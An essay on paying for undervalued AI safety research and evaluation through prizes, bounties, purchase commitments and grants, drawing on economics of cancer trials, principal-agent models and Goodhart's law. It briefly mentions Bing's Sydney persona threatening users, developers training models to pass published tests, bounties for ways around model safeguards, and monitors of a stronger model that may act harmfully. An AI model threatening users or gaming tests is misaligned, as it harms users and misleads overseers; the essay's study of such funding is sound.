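# Paying for AI safety research and evaluation that markets undervalue: prizes, bounties, purchase commitments and subsidies

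## Which safety work markets underpay for, and why

AI safety research looks for ways to build and run AI systems without causing serious harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse. Evaluation is the work of finding out whether a particular system is safe, or whether its developer's claims about it are true. The companies that build the most capable systems do a lot of both, as do universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Some of this work pays for itself because safer products sell, but companies tend to leave undone the work that helps nearly everyone and earns them almost nothing. Governments and philanthropists have faced the same problem with vaccines, pollution control and software security, and have tried to fix it with prizes, bounties, purchase commitments and subsidies. To do the same for AI safety, funders first have to know which work needs the money.

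### A test suite that nobody builds

Economists call something a public good if others can enjoy its benefits without paying and without using it up. A published method for catching a dangerous flaw in AI models is a fair example, because any developer can apply it without leaving less for the next. Benefits that go to people other than the maker are called spillovers. They create a gap between an output's private value, which is what it earns for its maker, and its social value, which is what it is worth to everyone, including the maker.

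Suppose a suite of automated safety tests costs $1 million to build and would save its maker and ten rival developers $0.3 million each. Its private value is $0.3 million and its social value is $3.3 million. Building it would leave the eleven companies $2.3 million better off as a group but the builder $0.7 million worse off, so nobody builds it. They could split the cost at about $91,000 each, but each company does better still if the other ten pay, since it can use the suite anyway once it is public.

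A funder who offers slightly more than $0.7 million would persuade the company to build the suite. If the suite would instead save the company $1.2 million, the company would build it without a reward. The spillovers would be just as large, but the reward would buy nothing. It would have no additionality, which is the part of the rewarded work that would not have happened without the reward. Large benefits to others therefore don't justify a reward unless the cost of the work falls between its private value and its social value.

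The imaginary builder keeps 9 percent of the value it creates, which is not an outlandish figure. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, cite estimates that drug companies keep between 2 and 20 percent of the social value of their innovations, and drug companies have strong patents. (Real test suites are a bit messier than the example. Developers can train a model to pass a published test, which does use it up.)

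### Ways of paying

A funder who wants the suite can pay before the work or after it. Money paid before is push funding, and its usual form is the grant: the funder picks a team, pays it to try, and bears the loss if the suite turns out useless. Pull funding is money promised for a result and paid only if someone delivers it. The main alternatives to a grant are these:

- An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for reaching a stated goal or for the best entry, for instance $2 million for the first suite that catches nine out of ten planted flaws.
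- A retroactive award pays for work that somebody has already done, with no goal announced beforehand. It only encourages new work if people expect more awards to follow.
- A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid report or small result of a stated kind, such as each new way around a model's safeguards.
- An advance market commitment, or AMC, is a binding promise to buy, or to top up the price of, a product that meets a specification and finds users. The funder might promise $100,000 for every developer that adopts a qualifying suite, up to some limit.
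- A subsidy lowers the cost of doing the work, through a tax credit, matched funds or free computing, and usually pays out whether or not the work succeeds.

### What AI companies already have reason to do

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the most direct attempt to sort safety research by its commercial appeal. It covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, grouped by line of research. Because companies don't publish everything, it also assesses whether each line would help a company's reputation, help with regulation, or make the product more useful.

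Four lines of research accounted for 69 of the 80 papers. The largest, with 31, was better use of human feedback. In the best-known version, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, which explains its popularity. Robustness (10 papers), which means keeping behaviour acceptable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, lets companies sell models for higher-stakes uses. Safety evaluations (9) help satisfy regulators. Mechanistic interpretability (19), the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, is harder to explain by commercial incentives because it benefits products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so its history and values may explain more than incentives do.

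Delaney and colleagues expected three lines to stay neglected:

- Model organisms of misalignment (1 paper) are models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave, so that they can study the misbehaviour. The work can alarm the public and invite regulation. It can also create legal exposure, because a company that knew of a danger looks more negligent when something goes wrong.
- Multi-agent safety (none) deals with harm that arises when AI systems interact, where it is hard to say whose fault the harm was.
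- Safety by design (2) would replace today's methods with systems whose safety follows from how they work. It is a distant bet that does nothing for current products.

These were qualitative judgements by three people, and their search missed some relevant DeepMind work on systems that interact. Later evidence suggests that the total volume of company safety research was never the main problem. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. By their count, roughly one in six company papers on generative AI concerned safety or reliability, compared with one in eight university papers. The mix of topics differed, with company work increasingly about alignment and testing before release. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt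 with high-stakes matters in deployment such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for that gap, and they may well be right, but the universities, which have no product to protect, managed only 6 percent. Academics more likely lack access, since the companies hold the usage logs and incident reports that such research needs.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) now hold back their adoption. A company that sells agents therefore has a commercial reason to make its own agents work well together, but nobody has the same reason to study how different companies' agents interact. *The Science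 of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, includes both model organisms and multi-agent risks. This is weak evidence that markets still underpay for work on these topics, because a funder may choose a topic for its scientific promise alone.

### Work a company would rather not have

When Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a persona called Sydney emerged and threatened users. A more robust system would have spared the company embarrassment, so Microsoft had its own reason to build one, even without a prize. Companies have the same incentive to do most work on reliability, on security, and on stopping misuse that reporters could trace back to their products.

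A company has less reason to build a rigorous test, because it might fail it. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have good reasons to develop safety evaluations, but also good reasons to develop ones that look demanding and are easy to pass, and that outside evaluators paid by the companies face the same temptation. If the $1 million suite has a one-in-five chance of exposing a flaw that delays a release and costs the company $5 million, the expected loss is $1 million. The suite's private value drops from $0.3 million to *minus* $0.7 million, and the reward needed for the company to build it rises from $0.7 million to $1.7 million. An outside group with no product to delay would build it for the $1 million it costs. So for unwelcome work, it can be cheaper to pay an outsider than the developer, provided the outsider can get the access it needs.

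Markets also underpay for replications and negative results. A team that repeats a published experiment and gets the same answer gives everyone who uses the result more reason to trust it, but has nothing new to sell. A team that spends six months learning that a safety method fails could save other teams the same six months by publishing, but if those teams are competitors, it gains more by keeping the finding private.

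Casper and Mindermann also include hardware-based verification mechanisms, which would let companies, or even states, prove that they are keeping a commitment without revealing proprietary information. These mechanisms could be very valuable once there is an agreement to check. Until then they have hardly any customers, and agreements may be lacking partly because nobody can check them.

### Benefits that arrive late: the missing cancer drugs

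Some research would benefit everyone, including the company that does it, but only after many years. It is hard to test whether companies neglect such research, because nobody can count the projects they never started. Budish and colleagues found a way to estimate the shortfall for cancer research.

A company that wants to sell a cancer drug in the United States must usually show that patients who take it live longer. This takes months with very sick patients, but it can take more than a decade with early-stage patients, most of whom would live for years anyway. Of two prostate cancer trials from 2011, a private company funded the one in patients whose cancer had spread, which took 3 years, and the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, funded the one in patients whose cancer had not spread, which took 18 years.

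Patents make the wait worse. They run for 20 years from filing, and companies file before trials begin, so a long trial eats the monopoly. Budish and colleagues put this in a small model. A drug costs *c* to bring to market. It earns the company a profit of *π* a year while the patent lasts, and is worth *v* a year to society for as long as it stays useful. Let EML (effective monopoly life) be the expected number of years of profit, and ETL (effective total life) the expected number of years of use, both discounted for time, for the chance of failure and for the risk that something better comes along. The missing drugs are those for which

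EML × *π* < *c* < ETL × *v*

The test suite's condition applies here too, with time added. Longer trials reduce the drug's value to both society and the company, but they reduce it faster for the company. Suppose the drug is certain to work and its value fades by 5 percent a year. After a 3-year trial, the company gets about 10.0 discounted years of monopoly and society gets 17.1 years of use. After an 18-year trial, the figures are 0.8 and 7.9. The longer wait reduces the drug's value to society by about half and its value to the company by more than nine-tenths. The gap is even wider if managers are more impatient than society.

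The economists matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Trials were less common where patients lived longer, with 8.7 percent fewer trials when the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher. The trial registry listed nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, about 6,000 for localised cancers, and only about 500 for cancer prevention.

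Blood cancers provide evidence against two other explanations for that pattern, that early cancers are scientifically harder and that demand for the drugs is weaker. For leukaemia and lymphoma, the regulator accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement (here based on blood cell counts) that predicts survival and is available much sooner, so trials can be short even when patients survive for a long time. If science or demand explained the shortage, blood cancers with longer survival would also get fewer trials, but they don't. Nor are blood cancers simply easier to work on, because where survival is poor and the surrogate saves little time, they get about as many trials as other cancers do.

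The extra research seems to have helped patients. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) compares survival in 1973 and 2003. Survival improved for both milder and deadlier forms of leukaemia and lymphoma, while for other cancers the gains were mostly among the deadliest.

The scarcity of long trials could reflect society's own preference for quick results, so Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials. The number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent for each 10-point rise in the survival rate, and the number of privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4 percent. Of the roughly 120 trials that ran longer than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were publicly funded. The registry lacks a sponsor for about half of all trials, so this comparison assumes that the missing data are unrelated to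 survival. The prevention drugs fit the same pattern, since all six that the regulator had approved relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

If progress against other cancers had matched progress against blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 a year that is $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. This rough figure covers the whole loss from slow trials, and companies' bias against long projects accounts for only part of it. The data also can't separate the effect of companies' impatience from the effect of patents. Williams (2019) says in later slides of *What inventions are we missing?* that the evidence bears directly on surrogate endpoints and on subsidies for slow projects, but not on patents.

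### How much of this applies to AI safety

The inequality also applies to safety research, but the numbers from cancer research can't be used for it. Cancer research has a ready-made list of possible projects, organized by organ and stage, and a regulator that happened to shorten the wait for some of them. Safety research has neither, and nobody has measured in this way which research is missing.

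The patent part of the explanation also mostly doesn't apply to safety research. A company that publishes a safety method loses its advantage once its rivals have read the paper. Budish and colleagues briefly mention a closer parallel: no profit-seeking firm would run an expensive trial of whether some pattern of exercise prevents heart disease, because it can't charge people for exercising. Firms often can't charge for the benefits of open safety research either, whether those benefits arrive soon or decades later.

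Companies are probably impatient about AI safety research, as they are about medical research. Delaney and colleagues expected that, even within research on human feedback, companies would favour methods that already work over those that still needed years of work, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. But AI changes faster than medicine, and a method that the next generation of models makes obsolete is worth little to companies or to society. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading advocate of highly theoretical safety work, moved away from it because it came to doubt that results would arrive in time. Companies may be overlooking long-term research that is worth funding, or that research may be too slow to be useful.

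Surrogate endpoints, measures that stand in for the outcome of interest, offer the most useful lesson. The Framingham Heart Study, which ran for decades on federal money, helped make blood pressure and cholesterol accepted surrogates for heart disease, and many heart drugs reached the market based on their effects on these measures. No single firm had much reason to pay for the study, since most of the benefit would have gone to its competitors. The AI equivalent would be evidence that a quick test predicts how a system behaves in real use. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists such evidence among its goals and calls foundational safety science a global public good. Schmidt Sciences funds this work and so has reason to rate it highly, but the economics support the claim here. Relying on a bad surrogate is dangerous, though. A drug can lower a marker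 that rises with prostate cancer without anyone knowing whether patients will live longer.

### What customers and regulators already pay for

Markets already pay for a good deal of safety work. Customers hesitate to use agents they can't rely on. Laws and companies' own commitments require risk assessments, and, as Casper and Mindermann note, the results determine whether a company can deploy a system that cost billions. An insurer that covers losses from AI failures has a reason to charge careful firms less. A funder who ignores these incentives will pay companies for things they were going to do anyway.

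However, each of these payers pays only for safety that serves its own interests. A customer will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, but much less for one that doesn't harm strangers. When a rule requires a company to get an assessment, the company will pay for a passing grade. An insurer cares about losses for which a policyholder can be held liable.

Some worthy causes also fail the test for a different reason. Casper and Mindermann judge the science on AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature and say that common standards and adoption are lacking, so a research prize there would probably achieve little. Sharing existing safety information may not need a reward either. Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety, and an agreement may be enough where sharing costs a company almost nothing.

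The more useful line therefore runs *through* most kinds of safety work, instead of between them:

| Kind of work | Who already pays, and why | What is probably underpriced |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Customers, who get a better product | Ways to supervise systems on tasks that people can't check |
| Safety of AI agents | Customers who want reliable agents | Failures between different companies' agents |
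| Preventing misuse | Developers, to avoid scandal and legal trouble | Lasting safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify |
| Risk assessment | Developers, to meet rules and commitments | Tests hard enough to fail, and evidence that tests predict real behaviour |
| New safety methods | Developers, partly to attract talent | Replications and negative results |
| Verification technology | Hardly anyone, until there is an agreement to verify | Most of it |

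These entries will go out of date. In 2024 nearly all multi-agent safety work would have belonged in the right-hand column, but customers have since started paying for some of it.

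## Choosing between paying in advance and paying for results

A funder who gives a grant for safety work that markets undervalue takes the risk that the team will fail. If the funder instead promises to pay for results, the researchers take that risk. They often know more about their own chances of success, but may not be able to afford the work before they are paid.

### Who knows what the work is worth

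Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts, under which a funder hires someone to do the research. Gallini and Scotchmer's *Intellectual Property* (2002) calls it the first formal treatment of how the choice among them should depend on what researchers know and sponsors don't. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that if everyone knew the cost and value of every project, a sponsor could pick the best ones and pay on delivery. Patents would be worse, because a patent holder charges a monopoly price and some people who would benefit go without.

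Shavell and van Ypersele (1998), in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, which reached print in 2001, credit Wright with showing that rewards beat patents when the sponsor's information is good enough. Their own model explains why. A researcher spends *k* on a project, which then succeeds with probability *p*(*k*). More spending always helps, but by less and less. Success is worth *s* to society. The researcher knows *s*, while the sponsor knows only how likely each possible value is. If the sponsor offers a reward *r*, the researcher chooses the *k* that maximises

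*p*(*k*) × *r* − *k*

Society would like the researcher to maximise the same expression with *s* in place of *r*, so a reward equal to *s* would produce the right amount of research. A sponsor who doesn't know *s* does best to offer its expected value. Researchers then spend too much on inventions of below-average value and too little on the best ones. Under a patent they always spend too little, because monopoly profits are smaller than *s*, but they spend more on better inventions, so neither system is always better.

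Patents do better than fixed rewards only when *s* is very uncertain. In a simple version of the model, with linear demand and a chance of success that rises with the square root of spending, the standard deviation of *s* must exceed its mean. Safety research may well be that uncertain. If 19 methods in 20 are worth $1 million and the twentieth is worth $50 million, the mean is about $3.5 million and the standard deviation about $10.7 million. A fixed reward of $3.5 million would be far too much for most of the methods and far too little for the most valuable one.

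Safety researchers can seldom rely on patents, but a funder can wait until the work is done to set the reward. Shavell and van Ypersele stress that a sponsor can base payment on sales. The sponsor needs to know as much after the work as the researcher knew before it, and often will, since researchers are also guessing when they start. For a free safety tool, the closest equivalent to sales is the number of developers who use it, but people can fake demand. According to *Prizes and Patents*, well-designed prizes can produce the efficient amount of innovation if innovators can't manipulate the market signals behind them, but not if they can use bribes or buy back their own products.

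Shavell and van Ypersele also show that letting inventors choose between a reward and a patent is better than offering patents alone. Inventors with modest commercial prospects take the reward, which makes their inventions available to everyone at cost, while the others keep their patents. A safety funder could similarly offer a start-up a fixed sum to publish its evaluation tool, with the option to decline and keep selling it.

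Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, argues that advocates of prizes ignore the economic damage done by the taxes that fund them, and that officials can't match the information in market prices. He objects to replacing markets with prizes but accepts prizes that complement markets. His objection therefore applies less to open safety research, which has few market prices to replace.

Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, also want new schemes to supplement patents, and recommend trying them in small steps. They argue that contests such as those of the X-Prize Foundation have spurred research but have typically rewarded demonstrations rather than products that people could use at scale. They would make payment depend on a market test, as the $1.5 billion advance market commitment for a pneumococcus vaccine does. A safety method that works once, on the model a contest's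 organisers chose, may likewise be useless to anyone with a real product.

### A prize that picks the team

Suppose ten teams could work on a safety problem. One has a 60% chance of solving it, and the others have a 5% chance each. Each attempt costs $1 million. The teams know their own chances, but the funder can't tell them apart.

A grant to a randomly chosen team succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105, so the funder spends about $9.5 million per success on average. Grants to all ten teams would cost $10 million and have about a 75 percent chance of producing at least one solution.

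Suppose the funder offers a prize of $1.7 million instead. The able team expects to win 0.6 × $1.7 million = $1.02 million, slightly more than its costs, so it enters. A weak team expects only $85,000, so it doesn't enter. The prize therefore screens out weak teams even though the funder still can't tell them from the able one. The funder gets a 60 percent chance of success at an expected cost of $1.02 million, which is nearly six times the chance that a single grant would have bought for about the same money.

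The funder doesn't need to know the odds precisely either, because any prize between about $1.67 million and $20 million attracts the able team and no others. But the prize keeps weak teams out only because an attempt is expensive. If AI agents cut the cost to $30,000, the weak teams would enter too, and the funder would have ten entries to check.

The example makes prizes look better than they are in another way. In *Push or Pull?*, Rietzke (2015) models a researcher whose ability only she knows, and finds that a grant alone is best if the funder can verify everything she puts into the project, because prizes overpay the most able researchers. A team with a 0.9 chance of success would collect $1.53 million on average from the $1.7 million prize for work that costs $1 million, while a grant would only have to cover the cost. Prizes are more useful when success depends on effort that the funder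 can't observe.

Rietzke assumes that even the least able researcher is worth funding. In the example, a weak team working alone is worth funding only if a solution is worth more than $20 million. For a solution worth $5 million, the prize is clearly better than grants. For one worth $500 million, raising the chance of success from 60 to 75 percent is worth about $74 million, far more than the $10 million that ten grants cost.

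### When the able team can't afford to enter

The prize pays nothing until the work is done, so the able team must raise $1 million first. A bank can't tell the teams apart any better than the funder can. If all ten asked for a loan, the bank would need about $9.5 million back from each team that succeeded, but the prize is only $1.7 million. Without a loan, the able team doesn't enter, and the chance of success drops from 60 percent to zero, which is worse than with the random grant.

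A team with savings may also stay out, because it would face a 40 percent chance of losing $1 million for an expected profit of $20,000. Suppose the team has $2 million and values every doubling of its wealth equally, a standard way for economists to model dislike of risk. It would need a prize of about $2.2 million to enter. If it had only $1.2 million, it would need about $3.8 million.

A large funder with many projects can bear the risk that a project fails more easily than a small team can. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, conclude that the buyer should take on more of the risk when the research is riskier, by covering costs or committing to payments in advance.

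In the example, the funder could pay half the cost up front and cut the prize to $850,000. The able team now risks $500,000 of its own money to win an expected $510,000. A weak team would risk the same $500,000 for an expected $42,500, so it still stays out. The funder pays $1.01 million on average, almost exactly what the pure prize cost. More generally, if the advance is *a* and the prize is *P*, both in millions of dollars, the scheme attracts only the able team when

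0.05 × *P* < 1 − *a* < 0.6 × *P*

The middle term is the team's own stake. It can be small. With an advance of $900,000 and a prize of $200,000, the able team risks $100,000 for an expected prize of $120,000, while a weak team would expect only $10,000. But the stake can't be zero, because a team with nothing to lose will always apply. The funder also has to make sure the advance is spent on the research, or weak teams will apply just to keep the money.

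Matching grants, which require researchers to add their own money, play a similar role in Rietzke's model. Larger grants require larger investments from researchers, so those with poor prospects don't gain by pretending to have good ones. Gallini and Scotchmer also arrive at a mixed scheme, but by different reasoning. They find that combining fixed payments with prizes is best when several firms of differing efficiency could do the work.

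Some good teams have no money to stake, but they can still stake their reputations. Gallini and Scotchmer note that ordinary grants work somewhat like prizes, since researchers who take the money and produce nothing find it harder to get the next grant. That threat is weaker for people who don't plan to stay in the field.

### Conditions that favour each

Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, argue that no mechanism is best everywhere and that comparisons make sense only within a particular research setting. For safety work, five features of the setting matter most:

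- *Whether the funder can guess the winner.* If one team is the obvious choice, a grant or contract is simpler. Hemel and Ouellette (2013), in *Beyond the Patents–Prizes Debate*, suggest grants where the government is good at judging projects, and tax credits where researchers know more about their prospects but have little access to outside capital.
- *Whether the funder can check a result cheaply.* A computer can check a formal proof in far less time than it took to find. Judging whether a policy paper is right may take as much expertise as writing it, which makes a prize expensive to run and easy to dispute.
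- *Whether the funder can say what it wants.* Brennan and colleagues think prizes fit best when the buyer knows its needs but not the technology that would meet them. A funder who knows neither should probably give researchers a grant and some freedom.
- *Whether the work needs to stay secret.* For about five years after their first flight, the Wright brothers refused to enter aviation contests or show their aircraft in public, because they feared that others would copy it, as Davis and Davis (2004), in *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?*, recount. Safety researchers may have a better reason for secrecy, if their findings would help someone cause harm. Private contracts suit such work, and so do bounties that require private reports.
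- *Whether half-finished work is useful to others.* Rivals for a prize, like rival companies, have reason to hide their partial results and failures. Grants can require sharing. Prizes can reduce the problem: Netflix, which offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, ran a discussion board where competitors did share their progress.

Funders can combine instruments when these features favour different ones. For example, the person with the best idea may be a poor choice to carry it out. In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, Che, Iossa and Rey recommend a cash prize together with a contract to implement the project. In their model, the innovator gets favourable treatment in the competition for that contract only if the idea is valuable enough.

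### The 2026 argument over safety prizes

The choice became more pressing in 2026 because much more money seemed to be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, roughly $38 billion by one estimate, and some of it will probably go to AI safety. Few people are available to distribute it. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders, had three people assessing more than $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025.

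Supporters of pull funding say it could absorb the new money without many more grantmakers. They argue that a grantmaker has to assess each applicant, while a prize sponsor only has to name an outcome and a price, and that people no grantmaker has heard of can compete for the prize. They also point to the private investment that some past prizes attracted.

This is true of some prizes. In the example above, the funder would have had ten proposals to read under a grant scheme but has only one entry to check under the prize. An essay contest has the opposite effect, because entering takes almost no effort or money and a judge has to read every entry. Pull funding saves labour when attempts take a lot of work or money and entries are quick to check. Otherwise, the experts who would have judged applications have to judge entries instead.

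Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (2026) is more selective, favouring prizes where the winner is hard to predict, a solution is easy to verify and publicity would help. He worries that people will exploit badly written winning conditions or guess what judges like to hear, and that even a well-designed prize might draw researchers away from more important work. He thinks the most promising subject is verifying how data centres use their computing power, because a sponsor can describe the technology it wants in detail. Alignment science is a poor fit for a detailed technical prize because nobody can yet specify a solution well enough. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, falls in between.

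Delaney offers three further arguments specific to AI. Advanced AI may be able to help judge entries later, which would take up less of scarce experts' time now. Some researchers are wary of taking money from AI company employees, and a prize with clear criteria and independent judges might reduce the damage to their reputations. And if investments grow quickly in the meantime, a donor who pays later can pay much more, perhaps more than twice as much.

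A reader of the essay objected that the investment argument works only if the donor expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, $2 million next year is worth no more to a researcher than $1 million now. The objection seems right, and researchers who have to borrow at high interest rates to fund their work will want even more compensation for waiting. The donor gains mainly when researchers have enough savings to fund the work themselves and no very profitable way to invest them.

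Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market site Manifold, wrote in reply to Delaney's post that people who like prizes underestimate how much work it takes to find good entrants. He thought that pursuing likely contestants, making it easy to take part and giving feedback quickly matter more than offering a large purse. He thinks the book-review contest of the blog *Astral Codex Ten* is very good at finding talented writers, but he found Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) much better-paid contests for criticism and for new causes to fund disappointing. He had also become less keen on essay prizes, but thought ambitious schemes, especially AMCs, were worth trying.

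Comparing two contests that asked for different things can't show how much money matters, because people review books for fun but few build verification hardware for fun. When an attempt costs $1 million, encouragement won't make up for a prize of only $50,000. But once the prize is large enough, Chen's point is strong. If there is only an even chance that the able team hears about the $1.7 million prize, the chance of success falls from 60 to 30 percent. Phoning the team might help, while doubling the prize would help only if it also drew more attention.

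Here is how the choice might come out for five outputs that a safety funder could want:

| Output | Instrument | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A device that restricts a data centre to running AI models, so that nobody can train new ones there | A prize for a working prototype, then an AMC | The funder can specify and test the device but doesn't know who could build it. A prototype is of little use until data centres install it. |
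| A cheap monitor that catches harmful actions by a stronger model | An inducement prize, with free computing for promising teams | Organisers can score entries automatically on hidden cases. Without the computing, good teams with little money might stay out. |
| New ways around a model's safeguards | A bounty with private reporting | Many people might find one, and staff can usually reproduce a report quickly. Publishing it before a fix would help attackers. |
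| A study of whether quick safety tests predict behaviour in real use | A grant in instalments, on condition that the team shares its data | The work is slow and expensive, and the early data are useful to others. A negative answer is as valuable as a positive one. |
| An assessment of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | A fixed-fee contract with a vetted team | The work needs secrecy and special access, which rule out an open contest. The fee shouldn't depend on the verdict. |

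## Defining the output, measuring it and preventing gaming

Suppose a funder offers a prize for a monitor, a small AI model that watches a stronger one and raises an alarm when the stronger one does something harmful. If the only requirement is to catch 95 percent of harmful actions, a program that raises an alarm at every action would win. The funder could add that the monitor may flag at most 5 percent of harmless actions, but if only one action in 1,000 is harmful, staff will still have to look at more than 50 false alarms for every harmful action caught. A usable definition needs a false alarm limit low enough for real traffic, a limit on running costs, and a list of the actions that count as harmful.

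Even then, the definition covers only test cases, while the funder wants protection in real use. The share of harmful actions caught in the test is a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for that protection.

### How a reward changes what a score means

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen even if nobody cheats.

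Attaching a prize to a test can make a pass much weaker evidence of quality, even if the test stays the same. Suppose 100 teams have built monitors for their own use, and 20 of the monitors are robust, meaning that they also work on attacks nobody has tried before. A robust monitor has a 90 percent chance of passing the test and a weak one has a 5 percent chance. About 18 robust monitors and 4 weak ones pass, so 82 percent of the monitors that pass are robust. Then a funder attaches a prize, and half of the 80 teams with weak monitors study the test cases until their monitors pass. About 42 weak monitors now pass along with the 18 robust ones, so only 30 percent of those that pass are robust.

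How badly a measure gets gamed depends on how much easier it is to raise the score than to do the real work. Formal proofs are hard to game, because the easiest way to get a computer to accept a proof is usually to prove the theorem (though the theorem may turn out to be the wrong one). A published list of 500 harmful requests is much easier to game, since a developer can train a model to refuse those 500. Before announcing a measure, a funder should ask a few clever people for the easiest way to score well on it.

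### When only part of the work is measurable

Paying people according to a measure can do harm even if the measure is accurate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the argument over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover, and thought a flat salary would be better. The paper uses a model to identify the conditions under which they are right.

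Here is a simple version for safety research. A team divides its effort between *t*₁, which raises a benchmark score, and *t*₂, which makes a system safer in ways the benchmark doesn't cover. The funder sees only the score, which is *t*₁ plus some noise, and pays *α* per point on top of a fixed fee. A unit of *t*₁ is worth *b*₁ to the funder and a unit of *t*₂ is worth *b*₂. The team also cares about the work itself, and gets a satisfaction of *m* from each unit of either kind. Its effort costs it

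½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + *c* × *t*₁ × *t*₂

where *c* is between 0 and 1. The last term is there because the two tasks compete for the same working hours, so more of one makes the other harder. The team keeps adding effort to each task until another unit isn't worth the trouble, which gives

*t*₁ + *c* × *t*₂ = *m* + *α*

*t*₂ + *c* × *t*₁ = *m*

In the second equation, each extra unit of measured work displaces *c* units of unmeasured work, so paying for the score helps only if *b*₁ is greater than *c* × *b*₂.

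Let *m* = 1, *c* = ½, *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 3. With a flat fee, the team does ⅔ of a unit of each kind of work, which is worth 2.67 to the funder. If the funder pays ½ per point, *t*₁ rises to 1⅓ and *t*₂ falls to ⅓. The benchmark score doubles, but the funder pays more and the work is worth only 2.33.

For these costs, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay becomes

*α* = (*b*₁ − *c* × *b*₂) / (1 + *r* × *σ*² × (1 − *c*²))

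where *r* is how much the team dislikes risk and *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the score. A more precise benchmark reduces *σ*² and so makes the denominator smaller, but it can't change the sign of the numerator. In the example the numerator is −½, so the formula recommends a *penalty* for high scores. A team can avoid a penalty by scoring badly on purpose, so the best practical rate is zero. The funder would gain more from finding even a rough measure of *t*₂ than from perfecting the measure of *t*₁.

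In the extreme case, an hour on either task is equally tiring and the work is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any pay for the score then draws all effort away from the unmeasured part, so a flat fee is best even if the team doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom penalise delay while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so penalising delay doesn't lower it.

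The result depends heavily on *m*, because a flat fee works only for people who would do some good work anyway. It is reasonable to assume this of researchers who entered the field because they worry about AI, but I wouldn't assume it of every company that bids for a contract.

Splitting the job between teams can also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak incentives. A safety funder could pay a bounty for each new way around a model's safeguards and give a separate research group a grant to study why safeguards fail.

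### Honest drift and deliberate manipulation

A teacher who spends more time on tested subjects is drifting towards the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a case of manipulation, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to the state test in 1989 to improve her own rating. People who drift are doing what the scheme rewards, usually openly, so the remedy is to improve the measure or make pay depend less on it. Manipulation falsifies the measurement or creates the problem that the scheme pays to solve, so it calls for checks and penalties.

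| Where to look | Signs of drift | Signs of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | They rise gradually for most entrants | They cluster just past the level that triggers payment |
| A fresh test of the same kind | Scores fall somewhat | Some scores collapse |
| Periods without payment | Habits change slowly | Behaviour changes at once |
| Records | The team can produce all its results | Runs are missing, or the team measured many times and reported once |
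| Work outside the measure | It shrinks | It may not change at all |

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. Manipulation also varies by scheme. Companies relabel ordinary spending as research, bounty hunters submit machine-written reports of flaws that don't exist, and sellers fake sales to collect a subsidy.

### Credits for destroying a waste gas

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to polluters in rich countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide. Nineteen of the projects were at factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick coatings. Making HCFC-22 also creates HFC-23, a waste gas that the scheme treated as 11,700 times as bad for the climate as carbon dioxide, so a factory earned 11,700 credits for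 each tonne it burned. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, burning the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008.

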